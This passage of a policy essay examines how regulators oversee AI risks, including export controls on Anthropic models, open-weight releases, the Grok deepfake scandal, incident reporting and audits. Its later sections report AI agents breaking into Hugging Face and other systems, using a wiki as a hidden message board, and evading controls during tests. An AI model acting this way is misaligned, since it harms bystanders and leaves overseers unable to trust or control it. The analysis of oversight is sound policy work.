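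According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a regulation that covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. But the letter restricted foreigners of every nationality and didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models served.

It's also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. US rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the US as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users send prompts and get answers without seeing the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

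The department could argue that access amounts to release because users can copy a model's abilities by distillation. The essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though engineers can similarly reconstruct source code from them, with difficulty. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

Anthropic obeyed anyway because disobedience could have brought criminal penalties. An American company with government contracts, foreign staff and a planned stock-market listing has strong reasons to comply with even a legally weak order, while a Chinese developer that has already published its weights has very few.

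### Risk, fame or hostility?

Officials had reasons to worry about Mythos that didn't depend on headlines. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, Anthropic had shown the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, then disclosed that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

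This account makes Amazon's warning look less decisive. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that the *Post* belongs to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, also played down the warning. He told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said that letters of this kind don't require such a review.

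The timing suggests that the calls mattered a good deal. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection. Within a day of Jassy's call, officials demanded that it withdraw the models. This was fire-alarm oversight, but the alarm came privately from other companies, not from the press or the public.

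Fame may have had a less direct effect. Anthropic's two months of warnings that Mythos was too dangerous for general release had made the model famous. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it (Kahn, 2026, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). In this case the publicity contained real information about the danger, so the effects of risk and fame are hard to separate.

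An administration official had said that no other model reached the level of Mythos. Ten days after the order, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce known software flaws. Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). OpenAI's release went ahead while Anthropic's models were still under export controls. One benchmark can't establish that two models are equally dangerous, but these scores make the official's claim hard to accept without more evidence.

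Hostility toward Anthropic might explain the difference better than fame, because OpenAI is at least as famous. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who had previously accused Anthropic of scaremongering, denied that this dispute influenced the order.

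In late June, however, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which both they and OpenAI considered "on par" with Mythos, according to a CNN report carried by Hiru News. OpenAI agreed to start with government-approved customers, and Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model. The company then announced a general release for 9 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The White House insisted that OpenAI had needed no permission.

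OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the order against Anthropic (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). Most plausibly, dangerous abilities drew officials' attention to both companies, and the officials' relations with each company affected how harshly they acted.

The order probably prevented little harm from the jailbreak itself, since attackers could get the same help elsewhere. A better argument for it is that it could have given the government time to repair its own systems before more serious jailbreaks appeared. Officials feared these would soon follow, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. It's hard to judge how much anyone repaired in 18 days, and defenders also lost access to the models.

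### Distillation and theft

Distillation harms companies that can detect it and identify who is responsible. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, Just Security reports. The White House took up the complaint in an April memo. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI.

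The advisory is unusually specific, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. It accuses Moonshot, for example, of taking millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models to build its Kimi models. It describes how companies hid their identities with fake accounts and resellers, and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of these campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them.

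A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations an attack on China's AI development. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported in November. Developers do commonly use it, and it isn't illegal in itself, but American companies complain that these rivals broke their terms of use and disguised who they were.

The advisory imposed no penalties. It advised developers to share intelligence and, more controversially, to secretly give worse answers to suspected distillers, a practice that could also affect innocent customers. It appeared seven months after Anthropic's disclosure, so officials weren't rushing to respond to headlines. But it's unclear how much the advisory was meant to address public danger rather than protect American business.

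Less action against theft is publicly visible. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That case concerned technical secrets, not a copied model. Security agencies may know of stolen model weights that they and the developers prefer not to announce.

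### Open weights

On 27 July, less than a month after Commerce lifted its order against Anthropic, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put the model within one generation of the best American ones. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that its abilities, low cost and lack of guardrails alarmed American security officials. No authority stopped its release, even though Commerce had forced a model with strong safeguards offline over a narrow jailbreak.

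The comparison is a little unfair, because Kimi K3 was probably less dangerous than Mythos 5. Lawfare cites a report from the UK's AI Security Institute that put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. But Kimi K3 was a significant advance on the models in that report, and a delay of a few months helps only if defenders finish their repairs in that time.

No US federal law clearly covers the publication of model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of certain closed models, but these excluded published weights, according to *The open-weight paradox*. The Trump administration rescinded the controls that May. Its August 2026 framework for testing models before release is voluntary and explicitly doesn't restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

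The safety and security duties in the EU's AI Act also cover open-weight models with systemic risk. As far as is publicly known, though, the AI Office hasn't ordered any such model off the market, and Italy blocked DeepSeek in 2025 under privacy law.

China's government is best placed to prevent the release of a Chinese model. President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI in a July 2026 speech, but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

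In 2025, long before Kimi K3 made news, American officials considered responding to Chinese open models with a trade blacklist, supply-chain rules, a public warning and an executive order that would have made US companies liable for security breaches if they hosted the models. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Publicity about Kimi K3 revived these ideas in July, but the framework issued weeks later still didn't cover open models. This suggests that public attention alone is not enough to produce enforcement.

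Banning an open-weight model after its release would mostly affect law-abiding companies, since criminals would keep their copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, because developers need huge numbers of them to train the next model and can't download them as they can model weights.

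### Chips

Chip enforcement gets far less attention than a chatbot's disappearance, but it can involve large sums. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. Cases like this stop particular shipments, and their effect depends on how many chips the government allows companies to sell legally.

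American policy on the spread of dangerous capabilities has loosened. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, wrote on LinkedIn that the bureau that stopped Fable and Mythos also lets companies sell advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds, CyberScoop reports. As of mid-July 2026, the bureau hadn't added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. But it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global. The larger budget could pay for many more investigations, but investigators can't treat a sale as smuggling if the government has licensed it.

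### Neglect or secrecy?

Counting only public cases would make proliferation look more neglected than it is. Commerce's "is informed" letters are confidential. The one to Anthropic became known because a product the company said had reached hundreds of millions of people suddenly vanished. If Commerce ordered a toolmaker by letter to stop supplying one Chinese factory, that would probably never make the news. The NSA's earlier push for controls on Anthropic's models became public only through anonymous sources.

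But secrecy can't explain all the inaction. Agencies can stop a theft without telling anyone, but they can't secretly prevent the publication of weights that anyone can download. Commerce can't secretly add companies to its blacklist either, because exporters have to know whom not to supply. On open weights and chip sales, officials knew about the danger and chose to tolerate it, mostly for economic reasons. More news coverage of proliferation wouldn't necessarily change that choice.

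There is a serious case for this choice, because so many people build on open models. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. But rejecting a ban doesn't require exempting open models from every safety rule. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban a "terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

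## When is it right for a regulator to follow public attention?

A regulator can reasonably follow public attention when the people harmed by a product notice the harm, can report it and be heard, and when acting after the first complaints still protects most of the others at risk. Sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) and some of the dangers chatbots pose to children come close to meeting these conditions.

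### Fire alarms and police patrols

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) makes the best-known argument for relying on complaints. It argues that the US Congress, which critics accused of neglecting its duty to supervise federal agencies, had found a way to supervise them that took less work. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge agencies in court, then waits for them to raise problems.

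Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, list the argument's assumptions: police-patrol oversight uses more of Congress's resources, members want credit and re-election, and agencies act on Congress's behalf. Members will therefore prefer fire-alarm oversight, because other people do the monitoring and each complaint concerns something voters care about.

AI regulators supervise companies, and their staff don't stand for election, so the point about winning credit applies to them only loosely. The point about cost applies strongly, since most regulators are short of staff. Complaints can also contain information that inspectors would struggle to find. Raustiala (2004), in *Police Patrols & Fire Alarms in the NAAEC*, gives the example of people who notice changes in a river's water while fishing there. Similarly, millions of people use chatbots in ways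 that no official would think to test.

All this depends on victims noticing the harm. Even with deepfakes, some find out only by luck. Tech Policy Press' *How the AI Deepfake Boom is Outpacing Europe’s Safeguards* describes a British sex worker who was searching Google for leaked photos when she found a fake picture of herself kissing a celebrity. Other victims presumably never see the images, so complaints understate the problem.

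Victims also need someone to take up their complaint, and some get more help than others. Seifter (2018) found that watchdog groups and journalists follow US state agencies less closely than federal ones, so a failure that would cause an outcry at a federal agency may go unnoticed at a state one. Victims of deepfakes have had unusually good access to power. In October 2026, the president of the European Parliament said deepfake pornography sites had targeted 60 of its members, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026). A rejected job applicant who suspects the employer's software is biased has no comparable allies.

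A regulator must also be able to trust the complaint. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, point out that informed outsiders save officials the work of monitoring but may mislead them to serve their own interests, so officials need to understand an informant's motives. Amazon, which warned about Anthropic's Fable 5, invests in Anthropic and also develops its own models, so its warning needed checking even though it could have been right.

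### The Grok scandal

In late December 2025, the social network X introduced picture editing for its chatbot, Grok (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). Users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and tell it to undress them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children, which then spread on X.

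Authorities responded within days. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 (ICT Business, *UK Opens Probe into X and Grok*) and gave it until 9 January to explain itself (Law Society of Ireland, *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe*, 2026). It opened a formal investigation on 12 January, by which time Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. On 15 January, Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's statement that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. The European Commission opened its own inquiry on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms (Rankin, *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images made by Grok*, 2026).

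This is a strong case for following the news, and it's hard to think of a better use of officials' time that January. The images appeared in public on a platform officials could identify, existing laws already covered them, and more people were becoming victims every day.

However, routine checks by the regulator, or a "police patrol", might have spotted the danger earlier. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published reports assessed Grok, even though X had built the chatbot into its network. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An official who compared these reports with the app could have asked about Grok before the scandal, although X might have argued that the chatbot was a separate service.

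Despite its quick start, the Commission's inquiry had been open for more than ten months without a decision when Vergnolle wrote in early December. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) had reported that an investigation by *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website.

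### From Grok to the nudification ban

The scandal also led to a new law. By 23 January, the EU was considering a ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes (Năstase, 2026, *Nudification blocks*). Legislators agreed on the ban on 7 May, Euronews reported, and it took effect on 2 December. It covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). It also covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's global annual turnover.

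*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, including over 6 million from the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but the sites' operators had known about the ban for months, and most had evidently decided to carry on.

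The Commission sent formal requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta about how they prevent the spread of nudification tools. Famous companies are a sensible target because obscure sites depend on their services. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* found that people could log in to six of ten leading nudification sites with a Google account.

The ban does less to address the source of the technology. The Next Web reports that an audit by the research group AI Forensics found that only 3% of the small AI apps it examined on Hugging Face moderated the images they produced. Governments have concentrated on named, downloadable products, but anyone can build a new product around a model that remains available. Even where public attention focused on a serious harm, it led officials first to the most visible part of the problem.

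### Chatbots and children

American action on chatbots and children began with lawsuits by bereaved parents. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of its chatbots. Newspapers covered the case widely. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Later that month, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide.

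Officials then moved quickly. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would be held to account for harming children. On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they test for and limit their chatbots' harm to young people. In October, California passed a law that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine.

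The companies also made changes. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September, and Character.AI announced in October that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Lawsuits, bad publicity and official pressure all came at once, so we can't tell which mattered most in prompting these changes.

The timing suggests that publicity influenced the FTC, which acted 11 months after Garcia's lawsuit but only four weeks after the Reuters story. Yet the FTC questioned much of the industry, not just the companies in the headlines. Its orders also went to Alphabet, Snap and xAI, and they asked for the sort of information that a routine inspection would collect.

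These cases also show how much a fire alarm depends on evidence. The parents could read their children's conversations because the chatbots kept written records. The number of children at risk is much harder to establish. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people of all ages, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed these users, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. But only OpenAI could have produced this figure, and complaints could not have revealed it.

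### Democracy, deterrence and certainty

Democracy is another reason to follow public attention. Regulators are unelected, and their choice of cases affects what the law means in practice. A 1979 article on the Cato Institute's website describes an ideal in which regulation works like a small legislature, with competing groups reaching a compromise that reflects how strongly each feels. On this view, officials who ignore a public outcry because they rank the risk low are substituting their values for the public's.

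The argument for following public attention is good for questions of value, such as how much a humiliating image matters compared with a financial loss. It's weaker on questions of fact, because people may be alarmed only because others are, as in the availability cascades that Kuran and Sunstein described. Attention is also a poor measure of what people want, since they can't demand action on dangers they haven't heard of. And elected legislators have already set some priorities, so the AI Office would be ignoring a democratic decision if it neglected systemic risks to follow the news.

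Well-known cases may also deter more misconduct than obscure ones, because other companies hear about them. The best evidence on this concerns government agencies. Feinstein found in *Congress in the Administrative State* that agencies' infractions were 18.5% less likely to recur if a congressional hearing had aired them. Companies may respond less, because Congress doesn't control their budgets. Publicity also adds little when a penalty can't be collected, as the fines on Clearview AI showed. Grok's owner, SpaceX, had more to lose. It put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million in its stock-market filing, Clubic reports, and other developers would probably notice a figure that large.

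Some forms of oversight also encourage concealment. According to a chapter in *Accountability Reconsidered* (2023), when watchdogs are ready to raise the alarm, politicians may try to reduce the chance of bad news even if voters suffer. The same incentive could discourage AI companies from reviewing their own tests, as Anthropic did.

The remaining argument is that present harms are certain, while researchers disagree about whether catastrophes will happen at all. Suppose a present harm does 100 units of damage, and a catastrophe would do 10,000 but has a 1% chance of happening, so its expected damage is also 100. If an investigation could either prevent half of the present harm or cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, it would avert 50 units in the first case and 10 in the second, so the present harm should come first. If the same work could cut the chance of catastrophe by three-quarters,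 it would avert 75 units, and the catastrophe should come first.

### The same amendment postponed other protections

The amendment that banned nudification apps also delayed the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026), the rules for stand-alone systems were moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into other products from August 2027 to August 2028.

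Public attention explains the ban much better than the delay. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, before Grok's picture editing existed, and said it would help businesses and avoid stifling innovation. The ban came later, and Michael McNamara, a lead negotiator for the European Parliament, told Euronews that legislators thought the law on deepfakes had a gap and saw the amendment as a chance to fill it. This was a policy window in Kingdon's sense, because a scandal created a demand just as a suitable bill was moving through the legislature.

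Industry pressure is a better explanation for the delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show compliance were also late, so enforcing the rules on time would have been difficult even without lobbying.

A lack of public attention probably made the delay easier. People whom an algorithm turns down for a loan rarely learn why, and their cases produce no shocking pictures for the news. Digital-rights groups did object to the delay, but they had no scandal comparable to Grok to point to. This is an inference, because we can't observe how legislators would have voted after such a scandal.

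The two parts of the amendment also suit different kinds of oversight. The high-risk rules require companies to assess dangers, keep records and arrange human supervision before anyone complains, which gives authorities something to inspect in police-patrol oversight. The ban prohibits a recognisable abuse that people can report, so it suits fire-alarm oversight. By adding the ban and postponing the high-risk rules, legislators strengthened the law where victims were already visible and delayed checks that could have found less visible victims.

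### Can a scandal create lasting protection?

The thalidomide scandal is the classic example in American drug law of public attention that was right to follow. In September 1960, a company applied to sell the sedative in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. In late 1961, doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States, where the company had given the drug to more than a thousand doctors, supposedly for testing.

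Most Americans learned of Kelsey's role from a *Washington Post* article in July 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had already spent years investigating the drug industry, but opponents had weakened his bill. Public alarm revived it, and President Kennedy signed a stronger version on 10 October, less than three months after the article.

The new law did much more than address thalidomide. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, even though thalidomide did work as a sedative. They had to report side effects and usually get patients' consent before testing drugs on them. The FDA also had to approve each drug explicitly, whereas previously a company could start selling one if the agency didn't object in time. These checks applied to every new drug, whether or not journalists were interested in it.

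Kelsey herself was relying on a law that came out of an earlier scandal. In 1937, a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. That law let her refuse thalidomide before any American had complained about it. Public attention to the 1937 deaths had faded long before, but the routine safety review it led to prevented a disaster that nobody had foreseen.

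In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs without making them much more effective. Other researchers disputed how much of the fall the law had caused. A scandal can lead to checks that are too strict as well as checks that are too weak, and the overly strict ones can last just as long.

Environmental protection under NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, shows how a response can fade. In the early 1990s, American environmental groups had enough influence in Congress to threaten the agreement. To win some of them over, the US government insisted on a side agreement that let any resident of the three countries complain that one of the governments was failing to enforce its environmental laws. A secretariat could then investigate and publish a "factual record", but it couldn't impose penalties or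 even conclude that a country had broken its promises.

The environmental groups lost their bargaining power once NAFTA had passed. Raustiala recounts that the three governments held closed meetings in 1999 and 2000 about changing the complaints process. They backed down after an outcry, but later passed resolutions that narrowed what several investigations could cover. By 2004, the process had received 43 complaints and produced nine factual records. Still, observers credited it with helping to protect a coral reef at Cozumel, and Raustiala reasons that the governments wouldn't have tried to weaken it if it had no effect.

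The two systems differed in who had to act once public interest had fallen. Under the drug law, companies had to bring their evidence to the FDA or give up the sale. Under the NAFTA side agreement, citizens had to find each failure themselves, and two of the three governments had to approve each investigation. The nudification ban is between the two. It has large penalties and doesn't need new political support for each case, but somebody still has to find the offenders.

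### Could the media do the job alone?

News coverage can also change companies' behaviour without any official action, by driving away customers. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models this with game theory. Developers choose whether to make a safe product, which costs more, or an unsafe one. Users gain from adopting a safe product and lose from an unsafe one. Each user either always adopts, never adopts, pays for a careful news source that is usually right, or follows a free one that is right only half the time. Strategies that do well spread through the population.

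The model's payoffs imply a simple condition for safety to be profitable:

*x* × (2*q* − 1) × *b* > *c*

Here *x* is the share of users who follow the careful source, *q* is the chance that the source is right, *b* is what a developer earns from each adoption, and *c* is the extra cost of safety. In the main example, *b* is 0.4, *c* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.9, so a developer earns more by being safe once about 31% of users follow the careful source. If the source is right only 70% of the time, the required share rises to about 63%. At 60%, safety isn't profitable even if everyone follows the source. Users who adopt everything or nothing don't give developers a reason to be safe, because their choices don't depend on whether a product is safe.

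The simulations showed that media could sustain safe development if coverage was accurate enough and neither good journalism nor safety cost too much. But once most products were safe, users tended to stop paying for careful reporting and trust every product, so unsafe developers returned until reporting became worthwhile again. Outcomes also depended on the starting point, and in one version of the model, 38.6% of more than a million starting points ended with only unsafe products and no users. A second version, in which people occasionally tried new strategies at random, could escape from that state.

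These results come from invented populations, so we can't use them to determine how accurate real journalism needs to be. In the model, each user follows at most one source, and sources make mistakes but have no political bias. The model also has no government, although Correia da Fonseca and colleagues think official enforcement is needed to ensure safety in all circumstances.

The model assumes that a product can harm only its own users, which is its most important limit for loss of control and capability proliferation. A user who reads that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice can choose another one, but Hugging Face could not protect itself that way when OpenAI's agents attacked it, because it was a bystander to the test.

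## How can enforcement be aimed at risks that are not in the news?

A regulator that waits for complaints will rarely hear about a model that evades its controls inside a laboratory, so officials have to look for such problems themselves. This takes staff away from cases that already have victims, and it is worthwhile only if they look in the right places. Nobody has measured how much it matters where officials look for AI risks, but three researchers have measured this for workplace injuries.

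### What better targeting is worth

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces. With its state partners, it can inspect less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). From 1999 to 2014, one OSHA programme aimed inspections at workplaces with high injury rates. Each year the agency used a survey of 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries to list about 3,500 with the highest rates and about 7,000 with the next highest. If a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on its list, software selected workplaces from it at random.

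In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used the lottery to compare workplaces that were selected with similar ones that were not. They studied 16,141 cases from the lists for 2001 to 2010. An inspection led to an average of 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They valued the reduction at about $125,000, roughly 35 times OSHA's cost per inspection.

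They then estimated how many injuries the same number of inspections would have averted under other rules.

| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries averted, compared with OSHA's programme |
|---|---|
| High injury rate two years earlier, then a lottery (OSHA's rule) | 1.0 |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times |
| Largest predicted fall in injuries after an inspection | 2.2 times |

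In the published abstract, the best result is slightly lower, at up to twice as many. The four-year rule needs only simple arithmetic but achieves about three-quarters of the possible gain. It beats OSHA's rule because one bad year may just be bad luck. A regulator that picks cases from this week's headlines is probably using an even less reliable signal.

The benefit of an inspection is less certain than it appears from these figures. The researchers' preplanned analysis, reported in Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, found only a 4% fall in injuries, or 0.8 per inspection, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the difference probably comes from how the two analyses treat workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later. The gains from the other rules are also estimates from past data, since OSHA never tried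 those rules.

All four rules start from recorded injuries, which seriously limits their use against hidden risks. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that targeting by injury rate misses firms whose dangerous conditions "have not yet caused grave harm" and firms that report inaccurately. An AI company whose models are slowly becoming harder to control could look safe by this measure.

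Even so, OSHA had far better information than any AI regulator has. Employers had to keep a log of every work-related injury. OSHA checked a random sample of survey answers against those logs and imposed large fines for inaccurate answers, as Johnson and colleagues explain. AI regulators need to build comparable records before they can target inspections this well.

### Incident reports

Officials can use mandatory incident reports to learn about problems that only a company's staff know about. The EU's AI Act requires makers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois will set a shorter usual limit of 72 hours, according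 to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

A shorter deadline makes no difference to incidents that the law doesn't cover. The New York and Illinois laws use essentially the same definition as California's SB 53, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI break-in so far has clearly met it. SB 53 didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

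Companies with no clear duty to report incidents were slow to disclose them. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google didn't tell the public for nearly two months, until the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

OpenAI's record with the AI Office is a better test of mandatory reporting, because EU law at least arguably required it to report. OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that, by 18 September, the company had filed no report about its agents' attack on RubyGems in May. Independent researchers had exposed that attack a week earlier. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks,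 and that it couldn't confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported the German-language wiki that its agents used as a message board. The Commission's spokesman said on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. The spokesman's statement is probably better evidence, though he might have meant the report on Hugging Face. The Commission would not say when the report arrived or which rule OpenAI had filed it under, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026).

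OpenAI therefore clearly reported only one of the three incidents, and outsiders can't judge how promptly it did so. That incident was by far the most famous of the three. If this is typical, officials will mostly learn from incident reports about events they could read about in the news.

OpenAI would argue in its defence that the law is unclear, because the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences and a break-in may have no consequences that qualify. The Commission's guidelines also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines aren't binding. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face but that the duty might not cover future incidents.

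Requiring companies to report near misses would close much of this gap. The Act doesn't mention them, but Hennis notes that the code of practice does. Companies that signed the code must reassess their safety measures if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. They therefore already have reason to track near misses, and sending a list to the AI Office would add little work. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make honest reporting less risky for companies.

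### Audits

Incident reports can include only what a company has noticed and chosen to disclose. An auditor who reads the company's records might find what the reports leave out, including early signs of loss of control that staff overlooked or played down.

The AI Office's questions to more than 30 companies in August are the closest the EU has come to a scheduled audit, and the answers aren't public. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed a White House accord in September that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, but signing was voluntary. OpenAI also let an outside organisation investigate the Hugging Face attack, but only after the harm had occurred.

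Random selection worked for OSHA partly because it had thousands of similar workplaces to choose from. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a lottery would be more useful for choosing which of their records to read. Even then, auditors could easily miss rare events. Anthropic found three break-ins when it searched 141,006 test runs. If each break-in had happened in its own run, an auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding at least one. A 50% chance would have required reading about 29,000.

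A more practical approach would be to require each company to search all its records, as Anthropic did, and have auditors check whether the search works. The auditors could, for example, hide a few staged break-ins among the records and see whether the company finds them.

Critics of routine inspection also worry that it finds only paperwork faults. In September, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing new models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including those for loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI might have skipped the assessments, which would be alarming, or completed them without publishing them, which would matter much less. An inspector who noted only the missing documents wouldn't learn which had happened. But a missing document can suggest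 where to look, and the Midas Project could spot this one without access to OpenAI's systems. California doesn't appear to have penalised anyone under SB 53 so far.

### Direct testing

An authority that tests a model itself doesn't have to rely on the developer's account of it. Direct testing suits dangerous capabilities especially well, because testers can look for them before anyone misuses the model.

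The EU's rules give testers broad access on paper. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs of what the testers do, so the company can't easily learn which dangers they are looking for.

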